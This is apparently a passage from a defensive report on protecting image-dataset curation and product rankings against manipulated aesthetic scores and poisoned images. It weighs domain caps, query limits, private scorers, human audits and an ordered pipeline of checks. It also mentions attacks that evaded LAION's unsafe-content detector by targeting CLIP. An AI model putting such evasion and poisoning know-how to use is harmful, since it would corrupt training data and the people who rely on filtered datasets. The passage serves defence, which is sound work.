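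Limiting how many images each domain can supply would make it harder to fill a dataset from a few websites. The 25 largest domains supply about half of the LAION images scoring 6.5 or more, and a limit of 1% per domain would cut their share to at most 25% of the original total. But 1% of that subset is 6,250 images, so a single domain could still supply all 1,080 poisoned images in the earlier LAION example. The limit therefore works better against bulk suppliers than against targeted poisoning.

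Query limits slow an attacker's search for a better score. At 20 queries a day, the 8,000 queries per image that Yang and colleagues allowed would take 400 days, but the 512 uploads in Cohen and colleagues' attack on recommenders would take about 26. Attackers could open more accounts, so a service would do better to count queries for similar pictures together across accounts. Hiding exact scores may add little protection, because the attack on recommenders worked almost as well when the attacker saw only the full ranking.

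Keeping the scorer private stops manipulators from using its gradients. Meyer and colleagues used an aesthetic model trained on their own collection of human ratings, but its input came from a public CLIP model. Keeping only the final layer secret is weak protection, since Croce and colleagues got most unsafe images past LAION's detector by attacking CLIP alone. The risk may be smaller for a private aesthetic model, because raising an aesthetic score is harder than disrupting a detector.

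Human checks can measure score inflation directly. To check their filters, Meyer and colleagues reviewed random samples totaling more than 0.1% of their dataset, or at least 12,400 images. They found that nearly 2% of the photographs from Wikimedia Commons had the wrong rotation, but they weren't looking for manipulated scores. If 0.01% of images were manipulated, a random sample of 12,400 would have a 71% chance of containing at least one. At 0.001%, the chance would be 12%. Even if the sample contained a manipulated image, a reviewer might not notice a faint perturbation.

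A good way to detect manipulated scores is to have people rate a random sample of images from each source without seeing the scores, then compare the average gap between score and rating across sources. If the gap has a standard deviation of about one point across images, the average for 100 images from one source has a standard error of 0.1 points, so an average inflation of 0.3 points would stand out even if every perturbation were invisible. The sample should also include images the filter rejected, because they show which good pictures it is discarding and whether it treats some subjects unfairly.

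### An order of work

A curator can apply the cheapest controls to the whole collection and save the expensive ones for images that pass the quality filter:

1. Store each image or record its hash, remove near-duplicates and limit each domain's share.
2. Score the images with a private model and apply the filter.
3. Score the accepted images again after a random transformation, and with a second model. Drop those with unusually large differences.
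4. Run a corpus detector on the remaining images.
5. Have people rate random samples of accepted and rejected images from each major source.
6. Check the hashes again before training.

Running the corpus detector after the quality filter saves time and can make a larger share of its alarms correct. In the LAION example, inflated scores raised the poisoned share to 0.17% in the strictest subset. At TraceGuard's average error rates, about 3% of removals from that subset would be correct, compared with 0.18% in the billion-image example.

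A ranking operator has to be more careful about false alarms, because each one can lose an honest seller sales. The operator could first limit the weight of the photo score and how often a seller can change a photo and see the new position. It could then rescore each new photo on arrival, using a random transformation and a second model. If the results differ sharply, the operator could use the lowest score until someone has checked the photo, instead of removing the listing. Reviewers should start with photos from listings that are about to reach the first page, especially listings that jumped after a photo change. There are few enough of these to check by hand, and they are where an inflated score earns sellers the most.
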